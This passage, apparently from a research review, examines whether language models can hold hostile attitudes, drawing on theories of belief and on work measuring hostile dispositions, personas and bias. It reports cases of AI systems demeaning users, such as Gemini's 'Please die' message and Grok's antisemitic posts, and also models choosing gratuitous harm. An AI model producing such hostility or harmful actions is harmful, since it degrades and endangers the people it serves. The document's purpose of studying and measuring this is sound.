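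In the paper on robots, Schwitzgebel concludes that an entity with no conscious experiences could at best be an in-between believer, because it would match one important part of the stereotype for belief but not another. He thinks intuitions about such an entity probably diverge. People are more reluctant to attribute an attitude to someone whose feelings contradict it, as when someone calls plaid dungarees hideous but is secretly delighted by them. A system that feels nothing has no contrary feelings, so this stronger objection to attributing hostility does not apply to it.

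A language model is likely to match the profile of contempt less fully than the profile of belief. Distaste and a sense of superiority are among the main things people associate with contempt, whereas believing that cobalt is two places from manganese involves very little feeling. Schwitzgebel also points out that the profiles of different attitudes overlap, so one set of dispositions can nearly satisfy several of them. The assistant's treatment of lorry drivers fits "believes that lorry drivers are stupid" best, "despises lorry drivers" less well, and "hates lorry drivers" worst.

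Under the theory that inspired it, the argument as stated therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that a model can be an in-between case of having a hostile attitude. Someone who wants the stronger conclusion can drop the felt dispositions from the theory and define attitudes by behaviour alone. Schwitzgebel says he has no strong objection to defending that position on practical grounds. But this changes the first premise, and the conclusion would then use "attitude" in a thinner sense than the one he applies to people.

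He expects ordinary language to drift that way regardless. People will find it useful to ask whether a nursing robot "knows" which drawer the pills are in, and they will drop the asterisk. If the meaning of "despises" shifts too, "the assistant despises lorry drivers" may one day be plainly true.

### Interpretivism

According to interpretivism (also called "interpretationism"), a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This definition doesn't mention feeling. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation should be accurate, powerful and tractable. A powerful explanation makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and a tractable one makes predictions that are easy to derive.

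Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is tractable but not powerful, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall. A woman's desire for coffee is a much more powerful explanation, because it lets us predict that she will go to a café, stop after several cups and perhaps want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will next want a coffee.

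None of the three criteria mentions experience. Lederman and Mahowald state that interpretivism does not require sentience, and they are sceptical that language models are sentient. They argue that many interpretivists should already accept that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will then write that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. The quickest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor. The model's trained weights also explain the output, but nobody can predict it from them as easily.

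Their criteria also rule out attitudes in very simple programs. ELIZA might fool someone for an hour, but it has no attitudes, because the hypothesis that it works from a stored table of responses predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes. The program that prints an insult after every third question also fails, because the hypothesis that it counts to three is as easy to use as any explanation based on contempt and always predicts correctly.

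In the case of the assistant and the lorry drivers, the main competing view is what Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism. It holds that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and pass on what people have written without having beliefs or desires. A library can hold pamphlets against lorry drivers without despising them. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view at length before raising the problem that models can invent new names for new things, and such names cannot get their reference from the training text. Hostility towards a familiar group doesn't raise this problem for bibliotechnism, because the training text already contains plenty of it.

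An interpretivist can answer that the source of a pattern is irrelevant, since a boy who picks up his father's contempt for lorry drivers has contempt of his own. The interpretivist's test is whether "it thinks lorry drivers are stupid" predicts what the assistant will do with tasks unlike anything in the pamphlets, such as scoring a job application. In the example it does, and the prediction is easy to make. If the assistant demeaned drivers only after a user had done so, "it continues in the tone of the conversation" would predict its behaviour better, and the interpretivist would have no reason to attribute the attitude to it.

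A low opinion also falls short of hostility. Lederman and Mahowald discuss beliefs, desires and intentions, but not contempt or hatred. An interpretivist could try to define hostility as a combination of the states they do discuss, such as a belief that lorry drivers are stupid and a desire that they do badly. Demeaning text is good evidence for the belief but poor evidence for the desire. Better evidence would come from a task in which the assistant could harm drivers without saying anything rude about them, such as choosing between two equally good routes, only one of which gives them a rest stop. If it treated them fairly there, an interpretivist would attribute to it a prejudiced belief and little else.

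### Representational accounts

On representational theories, to believe that lorry drivers are stupid is to have an internal state that represents them as stupid and plays the role of a belief. Behaviour is evidence for this state, but either can occur without the other. So Andi, with her sentence about giraffes, might count as a believer after all.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. An internal state must carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have been shaped by something like natural selection.

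Their main example is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes, simple programs that predict what a model's internal activity represents. The probes classified each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model had apparently formed a representation of the board from the moves alone. It also played legal moves in games that began with an opening the researchers had excluded from its training.

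To establish that an assistant has contempt for lorry drivers, a representational theorist would have to show that it uses a representation of them as stupid as its own view when it scores an application. Finding the representation would not be enough, because a model needs some representation of what a bigot thinks to continue the bigot's letter. A historian of prejudice needs one too, but she does not share the prejudice, because she uses the idea to describe other people and not to decide whom to trust or hire.

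Goldstein and Levinstein reach a mixed conclusion for a related reason. They think the evidence for representation is strong, but on nearly every theory, belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act. They think the behaviour of models in game environments suggests such dispositions, but they leave the question open. They also propose that a model's lasting representations would be in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, while its temporary ones would be in the activity that a prompt sets off. If so, a standing contempt for lorry drivers would have to be in the weights, even when no prompt mentioned lorries.

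In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin reviews several stricter representational theories, which give a firmer answer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thoughts have a sentence-like internal structure whose parts can recombine, and researchers are still investigating whether language models meet that requirement. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add conditions drawn from human psychology, including that evidence against a belief puts the believer into an unpleasant motivational state. Shevlin thinks models are unlikely to meet these conditions. He also suggests that the answer depends on what we want to classify. Vertebrate and insect eyes use different light-sensitive cells, so a definition of vision based on the vertebrate cells would exclude insects. That definition would suit some purposes but not a general study of sight.

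### Views that require consciousness

Some philosophers hold that only conscious beings can have attitudes. As Shevlin notes, John Searle held that only a conscious being can have states that are genuinely about something. On this view, if language models are non-sentient, the assistant has no attitude towards lorry drivers, because none of its states is about them. Further observation of its behaviour could not change this conclusion.

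Psychologists routinely attribute unconscious attitudes to people, which poses a difficulty for Searle's view. A defender can reply that those people are conscious beings, who may come to notice a bias they had missed. The reply is reasonable, but it shows how heavily the view relies on the general claim about consciousness. On this view, an assistant without consciousness would have no attitude towards lorry drivers, whether it treated them fairly or campaigned for years to have them banned from the roads.

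*Deflating Deflationism* argues that the everyday practice of attributing mental states gives us some reason to credit language models with metaphysically undemanding states, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, though later evidence could defeat that reason. It advises more caution about consciousness. A low opinion of lorry drivers would be one of the undemanding states, but hatred would call for more caution if feeling is essential to it.

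### Quasi-interpretivism

Chalmers avoids the dispute with his quasi-interpretivism, which keeps the interpretivist's test but calls whatever passes it a "quasi-belief" or "quasi-desire". Interpretivists would count a quasi-belief as a belief and Searle would say it falls well short of one, but both can agree that the assistant has a quasi-belief that lorry drivers are stupid, and can discuss what it will do next.

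The term also leaves open whether the system feels anything and what internal mechanism produces the behaviour. Congdon finds this neutrality unsatisfying and argues that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. We can predict the assistant's next reply without settling that question, but it is harder to decide whether to resent the assistant without settling it, since resentment seems to presuppose that the ill will is real.

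One objection is that language models are too unstable to interpret at all. If a model praises waffles in one conversation and eggs in the next, there may be no interpretation that makes sense of both. Chalmers's view is that we talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation, so the two conversations involve two entities, and each may be consistent. But this reply makes it harder to attribute hostility, because contempt confined to a single conversation is hardly what we mean by a prejudice against a group.

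Lederman and Mahowald give a different answer to instability within one conversation. People shiver, misspeak and invent memories, and we explain these lapses by biology without concluding that people have no beliefs. Similarly, a model can make some things up and still have beliefs about others. But they add that if a model gave radically inconsistent answers to further questions about Lu, the hypothesis that it had beliefs about Lu would no longer explain anything. If it did so on every subject, an interpretivist would deny that it had any beliefs. Instability is therefore a matter of degree, and an objection based on it has to cite a particular model's behaviour on a particular subject.

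Another objection is that the prefix "quasi-" hides how unevenly the assistant's dispositions match human contempt. The assistant may treat job applications exactly as a contemptuous recruiter would, but it does not avoid lorry drivers, look for others who share its opinion, feel embarrassed when someone catches it out, or soften after getting to know a driver over several months. The term "quasi-contempt" doesn't specify which dispositions are present, so a reader who knows only the term will tend to assume that the assistant has the rest of them too.

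Shevlin offers a more informative measure of likeness than Chalmers's prefix, which was not introduced for that purpose. He draws on the philosopher Andy Egan's work on delusions, such as the conviction that an impostor has replaced one's wife. People with this delusion often hold it firmly but do not work out who replaced her or why, and Egan suggests that their state is partly like belief and partly like imagination. Shevlin proposes describing the states of language models along several dimensions too, including how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion they carry. The assistant's view of lorry drivers might score high on combining with other states and low on emotion, but its response to evidence would be unknown until someone showed the assistant many examples of excellent drivers.

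### One model, six classifications

The theories imply different verdicts on the assistant that demeans lorry drivers, even given the same facts about its behaviour. In the table, the assistant is assumed to be non-sentient and to behave as steadily as described.

| View | Classification of the assistant | What could change the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel's theory, with felt dispositions included | An in-between case of contempt, and a closer match to a low opinion of drivers | Evidence that it feels something, or a wider or narrower pattern of behaviour |
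| A behaviour-only version of his theory | Contempt, if the pattern is broad enough | A narrower pattern of behaviour |
| Interpretivism | A belief that drivers are stupid, and hostility only if it also acts to their disadvantage in other ways | A rival explanation that predicts its behaviour better |
| Representational accounts | Undecided on Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions, and probably no attitude on the strictest ones | Discovery of how its internal states guide its decisions |
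| Views that require consciousness | No attitude of any kind | Evidence that it is conscious |
| Quasi-interpretivism | Quasi-contempt, with the question of real contempt left open | Behaviour too inconsistent to interpret |

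## When hostile output is a lasting disposition, and what has it

The six verdicts on the assistant that demeans lorry drivers all depended on the assumption that it does so consistently. With a real system, someone has to establish that first. The evidence is usually scattered hostile replies from different conversations, produced under instructions that outsiders may never see. It can also be unclear what to attribute the disposition to. Candidates for its bearer include the trained network, a persona and a single conversation.

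### Triggers, masks and mimics

We specify a disposition by naming a trigger and a response. Salt is disposed to dissolve (the response) when someone puts it in water (the trigger). It is hard to know how to test the claim that an assistant is hostile, because the claim doesn't include a trigger. A tester can ask questions three times each to check the more specific claim that the assistant tends to insult people who ask the same question three times.

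Because models sample their words, the response follows the trigger only with some probability, so the tester needs to compare how often it occurs with and without the trigger. If the assistant insults 4 per cent of the people who ask a third time and 4 per cent of those who ask once, it may well have a hostile disposition, but repetition does not trigger it.

A description of a trigger can easily go beyond the evidence. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) repeats the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning that, although it may be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting a certain state, we should not credit it with beliefs about rooms or temperatures, because it cannot tell these from anything else. If the assistant insults people just as often when they paste in a document that repeats a paragraph three times, then the trigger is repeated text, and saying that the assistant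 "loses patience with slow learners" would be an overstatement.

A disposition this narrow is also far from an attitude. Frankish works with theories in which beliefs and desires resemble character traits such as conscientiousness, so they must be evident in a wide range of situations.

Something masks a disposition when it blocks the response even though the trigger has occurred. A glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, but it survives a fall. Some services run a safety filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. If the model writes "You are too stupid for this job" and the filter replaces this with an apology, the user sees nothing hostile, but the model's disposition is unchanged. The service as a whole, including the filter, is not disposed to send insults, much as the parcel is not fragile although the glass inside it is. So whether a filter masks a disposition or removes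 it depends on whether we are attributing the disposition to the model or to the whole service.

Safety training is a harder case. It weakens the disposition if it makes insults less likely in every context, but if it does so only in contexts that resemble the training examples, the disposition survives for other triggers. A user who sees only polite replies cannot tell which has happened. A tester can try to find out by switching off the filter and using prompts that are probably unlike the training examples.

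Mimicry is the reverse of masking, because the response occurs without the disposition it seems to show. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to end every reply by insulting the user. The model would be following instructions, and if someone changed "insulting" to "complimenting", it would compliment the user instead. The parking-dispute study came close to this, since the researchers asked ChatGPT for an angry man's next line.

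Mimicry comes in degrees, depending on how much of the hostility the instruction supplies. "Insult the user" supplies nearly all of it, while "Be edgy" supplies very little. If a model responds to "Be edgy" with slurs against one particular group, the choice of that group must have come from something other than the instruction.

### One message from Gemini

In November 2024 CBS News reported that Google's assistant Gemini had produced a hostile message for a graduate student in Michigan who was using it for coursework about the problems of ageing adults. The message, which came after a run of ordinary answers, addressed him as "human", called him a burden on society and ended "Please die. Please." Google told CBS that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this response broke its policies and that the company had acted to prevent similar output.

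The message is clearly hostile, since it demeans the student and wishes him dead. It is also fluent and easy to understand, so "nonsensical" describes how badly it fits a conversation about ageing. No one asked for abuse in the reported conversation, so the message does not look like mimicry.

It is still only one message. People widely share messages like that but not ordinary ones, so we can learn from news reports that such replies occur, but very little about how often. In Schwitzgebel's terms, the message shows that the model has the capacity to produce such a reply, but not whether it has a tendency to.

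A researcher could have learned more by giving the same version of Gemini the same conversation, up to the student's last question, and sampling the next reply many times. If 40 replies in 100 were abusive, something in that conversation would be a strong trigger, and the researcher could delete parts of it to find out which. If none in 100,000 were abusive, the original would look like a rare sample. The rate could still be above zero, but after n trials with no case, it is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which here means fewer than about three replies in 100,000.

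Google's correction limits what such a test could show afterwards. A polite reply could mean that the correction had worked or that the hostile reply was always rare, and the test could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Traits as scores over contexts

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turn the idea of a pattern into a formal definition. They draw a context c from a distribution of contexts, d(c), and the model produces a response r with probability p(r | c). After several draws they have a list of context-response pairs:

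⟨(c₀, r₀), (c₁, r₁), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩

A "character trait measure", m, is any function that scores such a list, and a trait is a particular score, s. For truthfulness, m could be the percentage of questions the model answers truthfully. For hostility, it could be the percentage of replies that human raters judge insulting, threatening or demeaning.

A model's score will usually vary slightly from one list of contexts and responses to another. Ward and colleagues say that a model shows the trait s more consistently when the average squared distance between its scores and s is smaller. They define a character as a set of traits, such as 95 per cent truthful and 0.3 per cent hostile. A model acts as a consistent character if it consistently shows all of those traits. These definitions use only inputs and outputs, so they apply whether or not the model feels anything.

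A model can be consistent in this sense and still behave unpredictably. Ward and colleagues do not want to credit a trait to a model that answers at random and shows it by luck. But if a model decided by a coin flip whether to insult each user, its score over a batch of 10,000 replies would be very close to 50 per cent every time. The model would consistently show the trait "50 per cent hostile", although nobody could predict how it would treat any particular user. To rule out such random behaviour, a tester has to repeat individual prompts.

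The probability of seeing a context c paired with a response r is d(c) × p(r | c). The model determines p, the probability of the response given the context, but whoever chooses the prompts determines d, the distribution of contexts. Every trait in this framework is relative to such a distribution, so a report of a model's hostility is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

### How stable the traits are

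In the experiment closest to hostility, Ward and colleagues required models to answer yes or no to questions such as whether only men and women should have sexual relations with each other. They sampled 100 questions, calculated the percentage of answers that expressed anti-LGBTQ sentiment, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4's scores were lower and varied less than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-3. However, a model that expresses such an opinion on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily insult people.

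They also tested for intentions, using a behavioural definition. A model intends an outcome if it changes its response when the context already guarantees that outcome. For example, GPT-4 intends a man with a heart attack to call an ambulance if it advises him to call one, but tells him to take aspirin instead when one is already coming. In one set of scenarios, a model could help a user get a better job by spreading rumours about the user's superior. None of the models consistently chose the unethical action only when the goal required it. Meta's Llama models often chose it even when it served no purpose. Under the definition, these models did not intend harm as a means, but a model that spreads rumours for no reason hardly seems less hostile than one that does it to get someone a job. A test for hostility would need to score gratuitous harm separately.

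In their last experiments, Ward and colleagues tested whether traits change during a conversation. A trait is "stationary" if the distribution of scores stays the same from one stretch of the conversation to the next. It is "reflective" if the expected score in the next stretch equals the score in an earlier one, so the model mirrors what came before. To distinguish the two, they began conversations with ten harmful requests, such as how to falsify a police report, and added replies selected at random from harmful and harmless ones. They then measured how the model answered the next ten requests.

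GPT-4's harmfulness stayed roughly constant, whatever the earlier replies were like. GPT-3.5's average harmfulness did not change either, but its scores became more variable. OpenAI's older davinci model matched the harmfulness of the earlier replies.

The results for truthfulness were less reassuring. Starting with ten untruthful answers did not change any model's average truthfulness much, though GPT-4 became less consistent. When the researchers added more untruthful answers, only GPT-4 began to imitate them. They suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. If they are right, greater ability can make a trait less stable, and a model that stays polite through ten hostile exchanges might not stay polite through a hundred.

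All these models are now old, and the experiments used multiple-choice answers, some of them to questions that GPT-4 had written. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence of stability. The researchers asked 25 models for advice on 2,262 social dilemmas, let them answer in their own words, and sampled 20 answers per dilemma from each model. Even when a dilemma split human judges evenly, on average more than 91 per cent of a model's answers recommended the same action. The coin-flipping model would fail this check. The study covers only single exchanges in which the researchers told the models to commit to one option, so it doesn't show how steady the same models are after a long quarrel.

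### One model, two rates of hostility

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of contexts. A researcher tests model A with three kinds of prompt. Its replies are hostile to 0.2 per cent of neutral prompts, 3 per cent of prompts that insult it and 60 per cent of prompts that assign it a cruel character. The overall rate is the average of these figures, weighted by how common each kind of prompt is:

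overall rate = d(neutral) × 0.2% + d(insulting) × 3% + d(cruel) × 60%

Suppose that in ordinary use 97 per cent of prompts are neutral, 2.9 per cent are insulting and 0.1 per cent assign a cruel character. In a million prompts, the model gives 1,940 hostile replies to neutral prompts, 870 to insulting ones and 600 in a cruel character, for a total of 3,410, or 0.34 per cent. If the researcher instead tests the same model with equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the rate is 21 per cent.

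A second invented model, B, is ruder to ordinary users but less willing to play a villain.

| Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2% | 1% |
| Insulting | 3% | 3% |
| Assigning a cruel character | 60% | 20% |
| Overall, in ordinary use | 0.34% | 1.08% |
| Overall, in equal thirds | 21% | 8% |

In ordinary use, B is about three times as hostile as A, but in the test with equal thirds, A is more than twice as hostile as B. Someone choosing an assistant for a helpline should look at the ordinary mix, while someone worried about people who deliberately set up abusive characters should look at the 60 and 20 per cent figures.

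The mix also partly determines whose disposition the researcher has measured. In ordinary use, A's rate of 0.34 per cent mostly reflects the assistant's default manner, because more than half of the hostile replies go to people who did nothing to provoke them. When the mix is equal thirds, the rate is 21 per cent, but 95 per cent of the hostile replies come from the cruel characters, so it mainly reflects how the model plays villains.

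An insult rate of one in five hundred on neutral prompts could describe two different models. One might have a one in five hundred chance of responding to any neutral prompt with an insult. The other might insult everyone who sends a particular kind of prompt, which makes up one in five hundred neutral prompts, and nobody else. Developers could find the second model's trigger and perhaps remove it. Repeating each prompt a few hundred times would distinguish the two models.

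### The network and the assistant persona

The trained network is the most obvious candidate for what has the disposition. It stays the same from one conversation to the next, and developers change it when they retrain a model to be less abusive. In the example, all three of model A's rates are properties of the same network.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chalmers denies that we talk to the model itself. His reasons are that a model in this sense is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, that it does not change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much between contexts for a single character to fit it. Frankish also rejects the abstract model, because abstract things have no causal power of their own, and provisionally suggests that we talk to a physical copy on a server. Choosing a server is awkward because, as Beckmann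 and Butlin point out, one conversation may pass through machines in New York, Texas and California, while each machine handles many conversations at once.

Varying behaviour is a stronger objection to attributing attitudes to a network than to attributing dispositions. A disposition can depend on circumstances, as salt dissolves in water but not in oil. A network can likewise be disposed to give hostile replies 60 per cent of the time when assigned a cruel character and 0.2 per cent of the time when not provoked. But an attitude such as contempt seems to require a single outlook on people that would make sense of both figures, and the network lacks one.

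The assistant persona comes closer to having an outlook. Beckmann and Butlin reserve "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that recurs across conversations and can be read as a character with broadly coherent values. They regard the helpful assistant as a privileged persona because post-training biases the model towards it. They cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three open models answer questions in 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity. The roles differed most in how close they were to the default assistant, with teachers and librarians nearest and ghosts and demons farthest. If the assistant is a real centre in the model's repertoire, we can attribute the assistant's unprovoked insults to that persona.

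If we identify the assistant persona by its being helpful and harmless, every insult counts as a departure from that persona, and by definition the assistant never insults anyone. Some insults may belong to a different persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence for a second recurring persona, usually labelled "evil", which narrow fine-tuning can bring out. But we need a way to identify the assistant that does not depend on its good behaviour. One option is to define it as whatever character the model presents when no instruction or user request calls for a different one. On this definition, the rate of 0.2 per cent belongs to the assistant, whatever its developers intended.

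### Played characters and conversations

When a prompt assigns a cruel character, it seems natural to attribute the cruelty to that character. Shanahan and colleagues provide a framework for this, which distinguishes the simulator (the model together with sampling and a user interface) from the characters it produces, called "simulacra". In their view, a simulacrum can appear to have beliefs, preferences and goals, but the simulator has none, not even simulated ones.

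This also helps explain the forms that hostility takes. Shanahan and colleagues note that the training text is full of familiar plots, including the love triangle and the artificial intelligence that attacks humans to protect itself. When a conversation starts to resemble one of these plots, the model can continue it with a rejected lover's reproaches or a rogue machine's threats.

A played character may be too indefinite to have a disposition, though. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer who has not settled on a part in advance, and note that in twenty questions it does not settle on an object either. After one curt reply, there may be no fact about whether the character is a bully or just busy. The account also doesn't explain why a model would keep playing a bully while answering spreadsheet questions when nobody has assigned it that role. The explanation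 presumably lies in the network's training. Once a system can send email, it can threaten someone whatever character it is playing, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting for oneself and role-playing it then matters less.

Roles also differ in depth. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim on models playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. An assistant that merely plays Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed deeply into the role does not. So the user could test our cruel character by breaking off to ask, in earnest, what to do about a burn on his hand. If the model drops the cruelty and helps him, the assistant was only playing a role, but if it mocks the burn, the hostility goes deeper.

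The last candidate is the single conversation thread, to which Chalmers ties the entity we talk to. He draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which a procedure separates office workers' memories of work from the rest of their lives. One of these workers could detest a colleague all day and have no memory of him at home. Similarly, when a chat turns into a quarrel, the hostility may be steady throughout that chat but absent from every other conversation the model is having.

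An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives this idea some support. They took a long conversation in which a model, Qwen 3 32B, had come to present itself as a conscious being, and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then left the text unchanged but altered the internal results the model had stored while writing its earlier replies, shifting them about 15 per cent towards the assistant. It then called itself a "language model" all ten times. Evidently these stored results carry forward through a conversation along with the visible words, and a hostile manner might persist in the same way. The experiment is small, and Beckmann and Butlin describe it as preliminary.

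Thread-based accounts face a difficulty when a service switches models halfway through a conversation. For Chalmers, the same thread continues. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the new model cannot use the old one's stored results and has to build its own from the transcript. For example, suppose a model has planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" but has written only "His hunger" when another model takes over. The second model may well choose "habit" instead. If hostility stopped when a new model took over a conversation, it would be odd to say that the thread had been hostile. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think the disposition is better attributed to a virtual instance, their term for one model running one conversation. Jonathan Birch rejects both views because he thinks too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for anything to persist through it.

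This dispute matters less for hostility than for questions about survival or rights, because an experimenter can test what a hostile pattern depends on. Suppose a model keeps insulting its users. If the insults stop in a new conversation under the same instructions, they depended on the earlier conversation. If they continue there but stop when someone removes the instructions, they depended on the character that the instructions set up. If they continue after both changes, the network's default persona is the best candidate for what has the disposition, and running the same prompts on another company's network will show whether the pattern is specific to this network.

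### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted a string of antisemitic replies, which NPR, the Guardian and many other outlets reported. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. Unlike Gemini's message, these replies repeated the same themes to different users.

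On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the Grok account. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. The update had added unwanted instructions for Grok to tell it like it is, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said it had run experiments to identify the responsible lines, and that these made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread even when those posts were hateful. Musk had already said that Grok was too compliant and too eager to please.

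On xAI's account, the posts were largely mimicry, triggered by a hateful thread combined with an instruction to match its tone. The timing supports this, because the outburst began and ended with the update. The instruction also explains the content of replies in threads that already contained antisemitism.

But if the language model itself had not changed, as xAI's account holds, then in Ward and colleagues' terms the update altered the contexts, d, and left the model's probabilities, p, as they were. This implies, though xAI did not say so, that the network was already disposed to write such things in contexts of that kind. None of the instructions that xAI listed mentions Jews or Hitler, so wherever the thread did not supply the antisemitism, it came from the network or the material it looked up. Giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models would help show how much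 the network contributed. Grok's network would explain much of the behavior if those models replied with blunt jokes, while the instructions would explain more of it if they also praised Hitler.

Within days of releasing Grok 4, xAI reported that the new model sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier posts. The answer came from coverage of those posts, although it looked like a lasting trait that had survived a change of model.

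In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that French prosecutors were investigating a post in which Grok claimed, in French, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. Grok later corrected the claim. xAI had announced months earlier that it had removed the July instructions, so they are unlikely to explain this post. Still, the two episodes don't establish a single antisemitic disposition, because the model had changed and the triggers may have been different. We also can't calculate how often Grok produces such output, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar threads it answered harmlessly.

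### Asking the model about itself

Developers want to find a hostile disposition before the public does, and the easiest method is a questionnaire. Researchers have given language models statements that psychologists ask people to rate, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", but they disagree about whether the answers predict how the models behave.

Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) give the best-known defence in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. They gave standard personality questionnaires to 18 models and found that larger models trained to follow instructions gave reliable answers with suitable prompts. They also instructed models to adopt particular personalities and write social media posts, and the personality that software detected in the posts matched the questionnaire scores. This shows that an assigned personality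 can carry over between tasks. It is weaker evidence about a model's own default tendencies, because the same instructions shaped both the answers and the posts.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested default tendencies more directly. They took statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and rewrote them to be about giving advice. For example, a statement about trying to see the other side of a quarrel became one about recommending that others do so. They turned each rewritten statement into 16 realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, one in line with the statement and one against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and ten more chose the action they preferred. The researchers could then compare what a model said it would recommend with what it did recommend.

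In one dilemma, a flash sale on a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user has not checked his savings or his work schedule. All ten people said he should wait, but Grok 4 told him to book.

Self-ratings poorly predicted the advice that the 25 models gave. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because an obviously correct answer could hide a model's own leaning. The two figures are on different scales, so a self-rating of 3 out of 7 does not strictly contradict an impulsive choice in 55 per cent of cases. The stronger evidence is that ranking the models by self-rating often produced a different order from ranking them by behaviour.

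Other studies have found similar gaps. In one cited by Taubenfeld and colleagues, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots assigned personalities and found only a weak correlation between the chatbots' self-ratings and people's impressions of them. That result conflicts more directly with Serapio-García and colleagues, who also used assigned personalities. One difference is that Zou and colleagues had people judge the chatbots' behaviour, while Serapio-García and colleagues used software.

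None of the four traits is hostility, so the gap could be a different size for hostility. There is some reason to expect a large one, because safety training gives models a lot of practice at disowning ill will, and because a questionnaire is itself a context, in which the trigger is a request for a self-rating and the response is a number. A model's answer to "I look down on people who make mistakes" shows how it is disposed to describe itself, which may have little to do with how it treats someone who keeps making mistakes. A tester could adapt the method of Taubenfeld and colleagues by turning that statement into a few hundred conversations with users who get things wrong, some courteous and some abusive, and scoring the replies to each group separately.

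## Measuring hostility towards groups

A model can treat a group of people badly without insulting any of its users. Suppose an employer uses an assistant to rank job applications, and it ranks applicants with Turkish surnames slightly below equally qualified applicants with other surnames. No single reply looks hostile, so researchers look for this kind of pattern by scoring how the model treats each of two groups and reporting the difference.

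A difference in how a model treats two groups can mean several things. The model may associate the first group more strongly with something negative, such as crime. It may favour the second group and treat the first like any other. Or it may be hostile to the first group, demeaning its members or choosing outcomes that hurt them. Researchers often call all of these "bias", so readers can easily mistake one for another.

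Suppose a researcher has a model complete sentences that begin "We are" and "They are", and scores each sentence for warmth from 0 to 100. Sentences about "us" average 80 and sentences about "them" average 60. To interpret the gap, she needs a third score for a group with neither label, which she could get from sentences that begin "The people in this building are".

| Score for the unlabelled group | "Us" compared with it | "Them" compared with it | What the gap of 20 consists of |
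|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +20 | 0 | Favouritism towards "us" |
| 70 | +10 | −10 | Equal parts of both |
| 80 | 0 | −20 | Derogation of "them" |

Psychologists make the same distinction about people. Marilynn Brewer asked in the title of a 1999 paper whether prejudice is "ingroup love or outgroup hate", and *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper. The ingroup is the group someone belongs to, and an outgroup is any other.

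Derogation is not always hostile. An average of 60 could come from a few vicious insults among many warm sentences, or from sentences that are all slightly dull. Only the insults would be hostile output, so the researcher also has to read what the model wrote.

### Direct and indirect measures

Researchers can measure attitudes towards a group directly, by asking for an evaluation (for example, "How positive is your view of this group?"), or indirectly, by inferring the evaluation from associations or choices. The best-known indirect measure for people is the Implicit Association Test, in which participants use two keys to sort words and names as fast as they can. If a participant is quicker when "horrible" shares a key with one group's names than with the other's, psychologists infer that she associates the first group with bad things.

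"Implicit" and "explicit", by contrast, describe the mental process behind an answer. An implicit attitude arises automatically and is hard to control, whereas an explicit one comes from deliberate thought. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* that an indirect measure need not reveal an implicit attitude. For example, a man might be given a printed form and told to write one of two names beside each word on a list, with no time limit. The measure is indirect because nobody has asked him what he thinks of the groups. But he can work out what the form is about and choose his answers deliberately, so they may reflect an explicit attitude.

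It is hard to say what "automatic" would mean for a language model. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that a model uses the same parameters to rate a group as to match names with words. The closest thing to deliberation may be the reasoning some models write out before answering. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), such reasoning selectively reduces bias on indirect tests.

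### Biased associations in models that pass explicit tests

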